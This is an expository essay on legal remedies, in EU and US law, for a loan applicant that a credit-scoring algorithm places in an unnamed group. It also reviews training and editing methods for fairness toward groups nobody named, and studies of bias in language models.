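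They consider it wrong when many institutions repeat the same decision and so exclude someone from a whole area of life. Suppose that five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, all five refuse only 0.2⁵ of these people, or 32 in 100,000. If they all use the same model, all five refuse 20,000 in 100,000, although each lender is just as accurate.

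Exclusion on this scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. Predicting defaults well gives a rule some justification, though Creel and Hellman doubt that this is always enough. They also warn that competition may not solve the problem, because rival companies often train their models on the same data. For instance, image classifiers from different developers make similar mistakes when trained on the same photographs.

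Creel and Hellman propose keeping several models of about equal accuracy and picking one at random for each application, so that someone misjudged by one model has a chance with another. This would make the outcome even less predictable for Nora, which conflicts with Wachter's wish for stable rules that people can plan around. If every lender has turned Nora down, a chance of approval is probably worth more to her than a predictable refusal. If another lender would accept her, Creel and Hellman would have no complaint against the first bank, but Wachter still would.

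Their approach has a practical advantage for unnamed groups: because they worry even about a single person whom the models persistently misjudge, nobody has to identify what the excluded people have in common. An auditor could send the same invented applications to many lenders and count how many every lender rejects. The count would measure the extent of the exclusion, but not whether it was justified.

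### Privacy for a group that does not know it exists

Other writers treat such groupings as a question of privacy. Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in *Group Privacy*, observe that data analysis often targets types of people rather than particular individuals. They ask whether a group can have privacy beyond that of its members. *Open Data, Data Protection, and Group Privacy* describes the group's interests as a third set to weigh alongside those of the individual and society.

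Brent Mittelstadt, who later worked with Wachter on reasonable inferences, applied this idea to groups that an algorithm assembles. The members of such a group share a reputation without knowing it. If some fast scrollers default, the model may predict more defaults for all of them, including people who have never applied. Removing names from the data does not help, since the bank can place Nora in the group without knowing who she is. Mittelstadt would therefore give the group a right over the information that defines it. The strong form of this right would let the group control how companies process the information. The moderate form would require companies to keep the group informed, and the weakest would give them only a non-binding duty to educate people about how their data affect them.

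A group cannot exercise a right if its members don't know it exists. Mittelstadt answers that someone else could act for it, as in an American class action. The owners of a car with faulty safety harnesses, for example, become a group only when somebody sues the manufacturer. But car owners can check which model they drive, whereas fast scrollers would need either a description by which they could recognise themselves or a list of names from the bank. Some philosophers accept that organised groups can have a right to privacy but deny that most sets of people assembled by an algorithm can have one.

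Later work puts more emphasis on the individual. According to *A Theory of Group Privacy*, people can lose autonomy and control over their social identity through the groups an algorithm assigns them to, even if they remain anonymous. Mühlhoff (2022) uses the term "predictive privacy" for a related problem, in which a model compares the little it knows about one person with data from thousands of others who have revealed more. Even if Nora told the bank only what the form requires about her finances, the bank could still draw conclusions about her from the records of people who browse as she does.

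This makes individual consent a weak safeguard, because Nora has no say over what the others disclose. Mühlhoff's objection also concerns privacy rather than unequal treatment. He holds that using predictions about individuals to support decisions violates their privacy, so the neighbour who got the loan has the same grievance as Nora, although the neighbour is unlikely to raise it.

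## What existing law offers a person placed in an unnamed group

Wachter's proposal is not law, so Nora has to use the rules in force in December 2026. Suppose she applied online for an unsecured loan of €10,000 and got an automatic refusal within seconds. She has the refusal message and her own financial records, but not the bank's model, its web data or its results for everyone else. Her options depend heavily on where she lives, so this section covers them first as if she lived in an EU country and then as if she were a New Yorker.

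### Closed lists in EU equality law

EU equality law consists mainly of directives, each of which bans discrimination on certain grounds in certain areas of life. For loans, Directive 2000/43 covers racial and ethnic origin, and a 2004 directive covers sex. Directive 2000/78 covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. O Cathaoir (2014) points out that EU law does not ban disability discrimination outside employment, although member states may go further.

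Courts have refused to add grounds to these lists. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Case C-354/13* (2014) concerned Karsten Kaltoft, whom a Danish municipality dismissed after he had worked for it as a childminder for about 15 years. He was the only childminder to lose his job, and both sides agreed that his obesity had come up at a meeting about the dismissal. The Court held that the directive's list of grounds is exhaustive and that courts should not extend it by analogy. It had already refused to add sickness in *Chacón Navas* (2006).

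Under the Court's ruling, Kaltoft could still claim protection if he showed that his obesity amounted to a disability. Nora could similarly try to show that her group is a proxy for sex or ethnic origin, but Wachter thinks such links are rare in practice.

If Nora suspects a proxy, the rules on proof help her a little. A claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. These facts can be statistical. In Danfoss, a 1989 case about an opaque pay system, the Court of Justice required the employer to justify the system once an employee had shown that women earned less on average. But a refused job applicant has no general right to see the employer's files. In Meister (2012), the Court held only that a refusal to disclose anything can count as evidence. If women and men fare equally well at Nora's bank, and so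 do people of every origin, the burden of proof does not shift to the bank.

The bank could now check for a proxy more easily. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, widened the exceptional permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The permission now also covers companies that merely use a high-risk system. Nora cannot make the bank use this permission.

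### Open lists, and whom they bind

Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights bans discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, property or birth. The words "such as" leave the list open to grounds it doesn't name. However, the Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and the Court found that Kaltoft's dismissal, to the extent that it was based on obesity itself, fell outside EU law. In Egenberger (2018), the Court applied Article 21 between private parties, but the ground was religion, which Directive 2000/78 already covered.

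A newer law, Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, makes Article 21 more useful to borrowers. It covers most unsecured consumer loans of up to €100,000, and member states have had to apply its rules since 20 November 2026. Its Article 6 says that the conditions for getting credit must not discriminate on any ground referred to in Article 21 of the Charter. Nora can argue that this applies Article 21's open list of grounds to lending. The bank can answer that a browser and a scrolling rhythm are nothing like birth or property. It can also answer that Article 6 permits different conditions if objective criteria justify them, and that a tested correlation with default looks like an objective criterion.

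Nora has a better argument under the same directive, and it does not depend on any group. Article 18 requires a lender to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and it rules out social networks as a source. Scrolling speed is hard to fit into any of these categories. The bank might argue that it reveals something about a person's economic circumstances, but that reading would allow almost any data that predicts default. No court has had time to settle the point. A directive also has to be adopted into national law, so if Nora's country is late in doing so, she cannot enforce it directly against a private bank.

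Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights also has an open list of protected grounds, ending in "other status". The European Court of Human Rights interprets this broadly. In Clift v. the United Kingdom (2010), it accepted the length of a prison sentence as a status, even though it is not an innate characteristic. The Court still requires an "identifiable characteristic". A group that exists only as a number inside a model might meet this requirement, since anyone with the model can check who belongs, but the Court has not yet decided such a case.

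Nora would more likely fail for other reasons. Article 14 applies only where the facts fall within the scope of another Convention right, and the right to property protects what people own, not loans they hope to get. She would also have to exhaust the national courts and then sue the state for failing to protect her. A student whom a public agency had put under extra checks, as in the DUO scandal, would have a much stronger case, because the state itself made the decision. Once an applicant shows a difference in treatment, the government has to justify it.

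Some national lists of protected grounds are also open-ended. Finland's ends with "other personal characteristics". In 2018 the country's discrimination tribunal prohibited a credit company from scoring applicants by sex, age, language and place of residence without examining their own finances, and backed the order with a conditional fine of €100,000. This is the closest decided case to Nora's complaint, although most of the factors were familiar protected grounds and any applicant could have named the groups they belonged to.

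### A right to an explanation under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whatever group a person belongs to. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Nora's bank will probably rely on the contract exception, but it must still let her obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision.

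A person placed in an unnamed group can seek an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR, which entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about how much this required, until the Court of Justice of the EU settled much of the dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The scoring company later told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

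The Court held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. CK must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the system is complex. A complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough, because a layperson could not follow either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

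This suits an unnamed group well because nobody has to describe the group first. The bank can change one entry in Nora's data, run the model again and tell her, "With a browser less than two years old, we would have approved you." But many such statements may be true at once. If an extra €400 of monthly income would also have led to approval, the bank can mention only the income and include the browser in a list of the data it used. Nora would then know that the bank had looked at her browser, but not that a newer one would have got her the loan.

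A company can no longer refuse to give an explanation just by saying that it would reveal trade secrets. It has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see, so a judge might see the evidence even if Nora does not. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

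Article 22 has a well-known gap, since a bank can have an employee approve each refusal and argue that the decision was not solely automated. A 2023 judgment about the German credit bureau SCHUFA narrowed this gap. Producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone, as Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* explains. The new credit directive goes further by granting an explanation and a human review whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data.

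Compensation is harder to get, because Nora has to prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. Suppose she borrows the €10,000 elsewhere at 12% instead of 7%, which costs her about €500 more in the first year. If the bank's only breach was a poor explanation, that breach did not cause the extra interest, since the bank had already refused her. To recover it, she would have to show that the decision itself was unlawful. Cases can also take years. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, and in February 2025 the courts were still working out what the company had to tell her.

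### Social scoring and the delayed AI Act

The AI Act bans social scoring in Article 5(1)(c), and the wording fits unnamed groups well. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people "or groups of persons" over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. It applies only if the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

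Nora's web history is her best evidence here because it covers a period of time and comes from shopping and reading rather than borrowing. Her scrolling arguably meets neither condition, since it took a few minutes on the bank's own form, but she could still argue that the refusal was disproportionate. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave ordinary credit scoring based on financial circumstances outside the ban. Their examples of prohibited practices include a credit agency that decides on housing loans from unrelated personal characteristics. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the bank would cite its default statistics to dispute that the characteristics it used are unrelated.

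This ban has applied since February 2025, with fines, paid to the state, of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Nora can complain to the supervisory authority, which can demand the bank's records, but the Act gives her no claim for damages. The 2026 amendments let public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain documentation through that authority, so an equality body could investigate on behalf of people like her.

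Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The 2026 amendments left the article unchanged, and it has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act sets for provisions without a special one (*Article 113*). Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but the amendments postponed the rules that classify it as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Until then, it is doubtful whether the bank's model counts as a high-risk system.

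The Act may not help Nora even after that date, because it covers high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could argue that retraining on new data doesn't change the design, and so keep an old model outside Article 86 for years. Nora would still rely mainly on the GDPR in any case, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation.

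### Equal protection in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws, and it does not limit this protection to listed grounds. It binds public bodies but not private banks, so if Nora lives in New York, she could use it only against a public lender, such as a state agency that offers loans for home repairs.

Courts examine classifications by race or sex closely, but for most others they ask only whether the classification has a rational basis. The Supreme Court said in FCC v. Beach Communications (1993) that the challenger has to rule out every conceivable reason for the classification. The state does not have to produce evidence or show that it actually had the reason in mind. The agency's lawyers would probably only need to suggest that people who scroll quickly may not read the terms of a loan. The Dutch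 student checks might well have survived this test despite the thin evidence behind them.

A person can also bring an equal protection claim without belonging to any group. In Village of Willowbrook v. Olech (2000), a village refused to connect Grace Olech's house to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot strip of land for access, though it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue as a "class of one". The claimant in such a case must show that officials intentionally treated her differently from others in a similar situation without a rational basis.

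Eight years later, Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture held that public employees cannot bring this kind of claim. The Court reasoned that some decisions depend on subjective, individual judgement, so treating similar people differently is an accepted part of making them. A scoring model is not subjective in that way, so this reasoning may not defeat Nora's claim. But her case differs from Olech's because the agency's model applied the same formula to everyone, while the village departed from its usual rule for one household. Nora objects to the formula itself, so her claim is again subject to the rational-basis test.

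### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans lenders, including private ones, from discriminating against people because of their race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because they receive public assistance or have exercised their consumer rights (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2024). The list does not include the web browser a person uses. But the Act also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or tell them how to get these, whatever group they are in.

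A lender can't explain a denial just by citing its internal standards or a failed credit score, according to the regulation quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*. The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually scored. The lender has to name a principal factor even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The commentary's example is the age of a car, and the same rule would apply to "browser version". If the bank bought Nora's web history from someone else, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose that it used outside information.

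One way to select the reasons, described in the commentary, is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average. Suppose Nora gets 45 points for income (the average is 40), 28 for debts (the average is 30) and 2 for her browser (the average is 12). Her browser score is the furthest below average, so the notice has to list her browser as a reason.

This method works when a score is a sum of separate points, but less well when the prediction depends on combinations of factors. In the first example in the section on Meta's method, fast scrollers with new browsers got a prediction of 30%, but neither factor alone lowers the prediction below the 50% average. Another common method, Shapley values, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could enter the calculation. In this example, each factor's effect is 0 if it enters first and −20 percentage points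 if it enters second. The average is −10 for each, so both would appear in the notice. The commentary accepts other methods only if they produce substantially similar results, and it is not obvious that Shapley values do.

A lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. Nora would read "browser; scrolling speed" without learning which browser would have been better. In Europe, she would learn this from the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested.

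The CFPB used to explain in two circulars how these duties apply to algorithms. It took the view, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, that a lender cannot excuse missing reasons by calling its technology too opaque to understand. It also took the view that a standard checklist is not enough if its reasons are inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The statute and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons, so a private claimant keeps the right to them but has lost an authority to cite.

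To win, Nora has to show that the notice was missing, vague or wrong. She can tell from the letter whether the notice is vague, but to prove that the bank gave a false reason she needs its scoring records, which she could demand in a lawsuit. She could recover actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and her legal costs. The bank would not have to lend to her. If it sends an honest notice that names her browser, it has met this duty.

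### The retreat from disparate impact

Proxy claims have become harder to make in the United States. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* traces the "effects test" in the lending rules back to 1977, and links its removal in April 2026 to a presidential order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

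Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the Act protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later overturns it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that disparate-impact claims are still possible under the Fair Housing Act, for home loans, and under some state laws. The change matters most for credit cards, car loans and unsecured loans like Nora's.

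If Nora's group is unrelated to any protected trait, the change takes no claim away from her. But it may make it harder to find out whether that is true. Federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask about race when someone applies for an ordinary consumer loan, so neither Nora nor the bank knows the group's racial make-up. Lenders that feared a lawsuit had a reason to estimate it, and with less to fear, they may not do so.

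### Notices about algorithmic prices

New York requires sellers who set a price with an algorithm and a customer's personal data to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the requirement forced its members to speak against their will. A federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025, which allowed the state to enforce the law (Loeb & Loeb's *Now Enforceable in New York*). According to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Survives First Amendment Challenge*, the court found the sentence accurate and reasonably related to preventing deception. The federation appealed, and the state responded in February 2026 (New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee*).

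The law exempts financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, so it does not apply to Nora's bank. It would apply if a shop quoted her $900 for a laptop and her neighbour $800. She would not have to prove anything about a group. She would learn that the shop had used some of her data, but not which data or what other people pay. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation.

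Lawmakers are moving from requiring notices to imposing bans. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 to bar businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product, while still allowing genuine discounts (Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The state legislature had passed a similar ban in June. Within its field, such a ban protects unnamed groups completely, because it applies whatever the algorithm sorted people by. It is uncertain whether these bans will last. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, reports a new federal ruling that exposes personalised-pricing laws to free-speech challenges.

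### The strongest claim

In nearly every case, the bank, the seller or a public body holds the evidence Nora needs. The claims differ in how much of it she has to obtain before she can start.

| Claim | What Nora must prove | What she can win | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU equality directives | A link to sex or ethnic origin | Compensation | Her group has no such link |
| European Convention, Article 14 | Worse treatment because of a status, within the scope of another right | Damages from the state | A private loan is probably out of scope |
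| EU consumer credit rules | The bank relied on data that are not financial or economic | Depends on national law | Untested, and some countries may be late |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An automated decision with a significant effect | An explanation and human review | The reviewer can refuse her again |
| AI Act, social scoring | Scoring over time, with unrelated or disproportionate consequences | Action by a regulator | No damages, and the bank will call the data relevant |
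| US equal protection | A public lender with no conceivable reason | A court order or damages | Almost any reason will do |
| US duty to give reasons | A missing, vague or inaccurate notice | Damages and legal costs | An honest notice ends the claim |
| New York price notice | Nothing, as the state enforces it | A notice | Banks are exempt |

In Europe, Nora's strongest claim is to an explanation under the GDPR. She needs only the refusal message to make it, the Court of Justice has confirmed the right, and secrecy does not defeat it. Lenders in the United States must also give reasons for a refusal, in less detail but with clearer consequences if they fail to. To get the loan itself, she would have to use the explanation in a second claim. In Europe, the most promising basis for that claim is the limits on data in the new credit rules. In the United States, she has no comparable claim against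 a private bank unless her group turns out to be a proxy for a protected one or a state law gives her a claim.

The GDPR lets her authorise a non-profit organisation to represent her. If the organisation gathered explanations from 300 refused applicants, and 80 of them had learnt that a newer browser would have changed the result, it would have found part of a group that none of the 80 knew existed. It would still need the bank's records to see how applicants with similar finances had fared.

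## Training models to treat people equally

Nora can bring a claim only after the bank has refused her. A developer could try to prevent the refusal by training the model to treat people equally. But developers can only write training examples about groups they have thought of, so it is important to know whether a model that has learned not to mark down women or Muslims will also stop marking down people who scroll fast and use old browsers.

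### What developers write down

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, includes fairness and equality among the many values Claude should weigh, without limiting them to particular groups. It also has a firmer rule that Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against users because of a protected characteristic, whatever the business instructs. That rule covers only protected groups, so Nora could appeal to the general values but not to the rule.

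OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026, and it now has five headings: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of the headings mentions fairness or protected groups. Care comes closest because it includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That wording is general enough to include anyone, but society has no norms about how to treat an unnamed group such as fast scrollers, as it does for women and ethnic minorities.

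OpenAI relies on its models to extend what they learn, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says they should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Unequal treatment of an unnamed group is a hard case because the model must first detect it.

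### Training for the worst-off share

One kind of training avoids this difficulty because it does not refer to groups. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A group that makes up 2% of the people has only 2% of the weight in that average, so a model can do badly on the group while barely raising the average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that the problem can grow over time. If a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with a certain accent, some people with that accent stop using it, and the next version is trained on even less of their speech.

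The alternative is to minimise the average loss of the worst-off share α of people, whoever they are. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the formula for this quantity:

L(α) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(ℓ − η, 0)] }

ℓ is a person's loss, E is the average over everyone, and η is a threshold. At the best threshold, only the worst-off share have losses above it, and the expression equals their average loss.

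Suppose ten people borrowed from the bank, and two of them are fast scrollers with old browsers. The bank can choose between two models, with these log losses:

| | Each of the eight others | Each of the two fast scrollers | Average of all ten | Average of the worst two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.46 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.7 |

Model A gave the actual outcome a probability of 82% for each of the eight people and 22% for each of the two. Model B gave it 61% and 50%. Ordinary training favors A because its average loss is lower. With α = 0.2, training minimizes the average loss of the worst-off two people, which favors B. For model A, a threshold of 0.2 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.26 = 1.5, as in the table. The bank doesn't need to know that the two people have anything in common. Predictions for the other eight are less accurate under B.

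This approach's guarantee covers every group that makes up at least a share α of the people. No such group can have a higher average loss than the worst-off share α, which consists of the people with the highest losses. This is true even of groups that people can't make sense of and that no feature in the data would reveal, whereas multicalibration covers only groups that a computation can pick out. But the worst-off share may just be the people about whom the model happened to be wrong, rather than a group in any useful sense.

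Hashimoto and colleagues used a harsher version, which squares the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold, so a loss 2 above the threshold counts four times as much as a loss 1 above it. To protect groups as small as 20% of people, their version covers every reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original, including some that put all the weight on about 6% of people.

They tested it on a program that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained the program on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, and paid people to type tweets with its help and rate it. They used the ratings to simulate how the user base would change over time. Compared with ordinary training, the new method raised the median satisfaction of minority users from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. The majority's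 figures fell slightly.

Even so, Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach "unsuitable for high-stakes fairness applications" such as loans and admissions, partly because the people it protects may not be the demographic groups known to suffer from historical bias. This matters less for Nora, whose group is not one of those. The bigger problem for her is that the method, like MCGrad, learns from true outcomes, and the bank has none for the people it refused.

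### When errors in the data take over

Suppose two of the eight other borrowers repaid their loans, but the bank's records wrongly show that they defaulted. Model A gave each of them an 82% chance of repaying, so the recorded outcome had a probability of 18%. That makes their loss 1.7, which is higher than the fast scrollers' 1.5. These two are now the worst-off, so the fast scrollers no longer affect the training at all, and the training instead pushes the model to predict default for two reliable people. This problem gets worse as the model gets better. If the model had given them a 99% chance of repaying, their loss would have been 4.6.

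Zhai and colleagues showed the effect on COMPAS, a dataset about whether people who have been arrested reoffend. Training for the worst-off gave lower and much less stable accuracy than ordinary training, even for the worst-treated of four demographic groups. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 cases over several rounds, each time taking those that an ordinary model fitted worst, and training for the worst-off became accurate and stable. When they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels, training for the worst-off deteriorated again, while ordinary training was barely affected.

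Their remedy is to set aside a fraction of the cases with the highest losses and then train for the worst-off share of the rest. This improved accuracy and stability on the original data. But it relies on the size of the loss, which can't distinguish errors from neglected people. In the example with correct records, a bank that set aside the fifth with the highest losses would discard exactly the two fast scrollers. Model A would then score 0.2 and model B 0.5, so the bank would choose the model that treats the fast scrollers worse. A smaller fraction would reduce this risk but let more errors through, and the bank doesn't know how many errors its records contain.

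The remedy can also fail to remove false data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes a case in which training starts close to the false data. The false cases then have low losses, so the procedure keeps them, discards genuine cases and moves closer to the false ones.

### An adversary that has to find a pattern

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, try to separate neglected people from errors by requiring a pattern. They train two models against each other. The learner predicts outcomes, and the adversary gives each person a weight based on their features and recorded outcome. The learner tries to make the weighted loss small and the adversary tries to make it large:

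min over θ, max over φ of Σᵢ λ(xᵢ, yᵢ) · ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ and φ are the settings of the learner and the adversary, xᵢ and yᵢ are person i's features and outcome, h(xᵢ) is the prediction, and λᵢ is that person's weight. The adversary gives person i a score fᵢ between 0 and 1, and the weight is λᵢ = 1 + n·fᵢ/Σf, where n is the number of people. If the adversary gives the two fast scrollers a score of 1 and the other eight a score of 0, each fast scroller has a weight of 1 + 10/2 = 6, and everyone else has a weight of 1.

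The adversary can do this only if it can learn a rule that separates the fast scrollers from everyone else. A simple adversary usually can't single out two random clerical errors, because no rule it can learn covers both. A more flexible one might find the rule "good finances but a recorded default", but that also covers people with good finances who really did default. Lahoti and colleagues warn that flexible adversaries risk focusing on outliers, and a simple linear one worked best on their small datasets.

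They removed race and sex from the data before training, then used them to check the results. The table shows AUC for the demographic group with the lowest score. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For Hashimoto and colleagues' method, the table uses the version tuned for the best overall AUC.

| Prediction task | Ordinary training | Hashimoto and colleagues | Adversary |
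|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| Law school admission | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| Reoffending | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The adversary helped the worst-off group by about one percentage point on two datasets but did slightly worse than ordinary training on the third, the reoffending data. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the failure to noisy records and to race being hard to infer from the other data. A linear model guessed race correctly for 61% of people in the reoffending data, compared with 90% and 94% in the other two datasets. Those figures are hard to compare, because always guessing "white" also scores well where most people are white. Lahoti and colleagues also tested the effect of flipping labels at random in the income data. Both the adversary and Hashimoto and colleagues' method got worse, but the latter worsened sharply once the share of wrong labels exceeded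 the 20% share of people it was set to protect.

This is a real but modest case of fairness extending to groups that training never mentioned. The groups were easy to name, however, and absent only from the data. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the method's success is difficult to judge without demographic records, and no such records exist for an incomprehensible group. A linear adversary would also miss some groups entirely. One such group is the applicants whom the bank underrated in the first example of the section on Meta's method, because no weighted sum of the two features separates them from the others.

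### Fairness prompts and edited activations

A language model that screens résumés is harder to train in this way because there is often no recorded outcome to compare its answers with. Developers instead teach it norms, and employers add instructions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still prevent bias in realistic settings. They gave models résumés that differed only in the signs of a candidate's race or sex, along with one of four instructions against bias.

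With the instructions and a bare description of the task, the models invited all groups to interviews at nearly the same rate. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and to between 6 and 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When those three models wrote out their reasoning first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the employer asked for only the top 10% of candidates.

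Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing all the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even in 63 cases where a changed demographic signal had reversed the decision. Models that had learned to ignore whatever is irrelevant to the job should not have consistently favoured any group. The results fit better with the models having learned something about particular groups, though nobody has traced the preference to its source in training.

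Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations directly. At each layer, they proceeded as follows:

1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people.
2. Take the difference between the averages, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. This gives a direction u.
3. Find the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction.
4. Replace each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, which moves it to the midpoint and leaves everything else unchanged.

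If texts about white candidates average 3 along the direction and texts about Black candidates average 1, the midpoint is 2, and every candidate's value is set to 2. The researchers did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two Gemma-3 models.

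The correction generalised to cues that Karvonen and Marks had not used to find the directions. They had used short invented scenarios, but the edit also reduced a gap that appeared when real résumés mentioned either a historically Black college or a mostly white one. The colleges were new signs of the same attribute, so this result gives no reason to expect that removing the direction for race would lead to fairer treatment of other groups, such as dog owners. The researchers tested only two attributes, each with two values.

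The method requires a list of the group's members, but the group doesn't need a name. If an auditor had found group 4,017 in the previous example, the bank could compute a direction from the group's members and similar applicants outside it, then move everyone to the midpoint. But someone has to find the group first. Editing a direction that nobody can interpret is also risky, because the direction may carry information about repayment that the bank has good reason to use.

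### Models that pass the test and keep the association

Training can also teach a model to give fair answers to familiar questions while leaving its other behaviour unchanged. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did very well. For example, when a question did not contain enough information to choose between two people, GPT-4 said so 98% of the time.

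The researchers then adapted a test that psychologists use on people. The model receives a list of words and writes one of two group labels next to each. The score is the share of words in one category that get the stereotypical label, plus the same share for the other category, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one printed answer, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to "boy" and five of seven arts subjects to "girl", so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", so it scored 1, the maximum.

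Across eight models, word associations showed a measurable bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Such associations do not harm anyone by themselves, so the researchers also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one. The biases in decisions were weaker than those in word associations, but also appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

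These decisions point in the opposite direction from those in Karvonen and Marks's study. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. One asked whether to interview a single candidate, and the other asked how to divide two jobs between two people. But both show that good results in one format don't guarantee good results in another, even for groups that developers have worked on for years. So it is risky to assume that the same training protects groups that nobody has worked on.

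Reasoning before answering seems to help some models. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test for 15 of the stereotypes, 50 times each, with and without reasoning:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
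| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The score fell by about 69% for GPT and Claude and hardly at all for the other two. The GPT comparison is less controlled than the others because it uses two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

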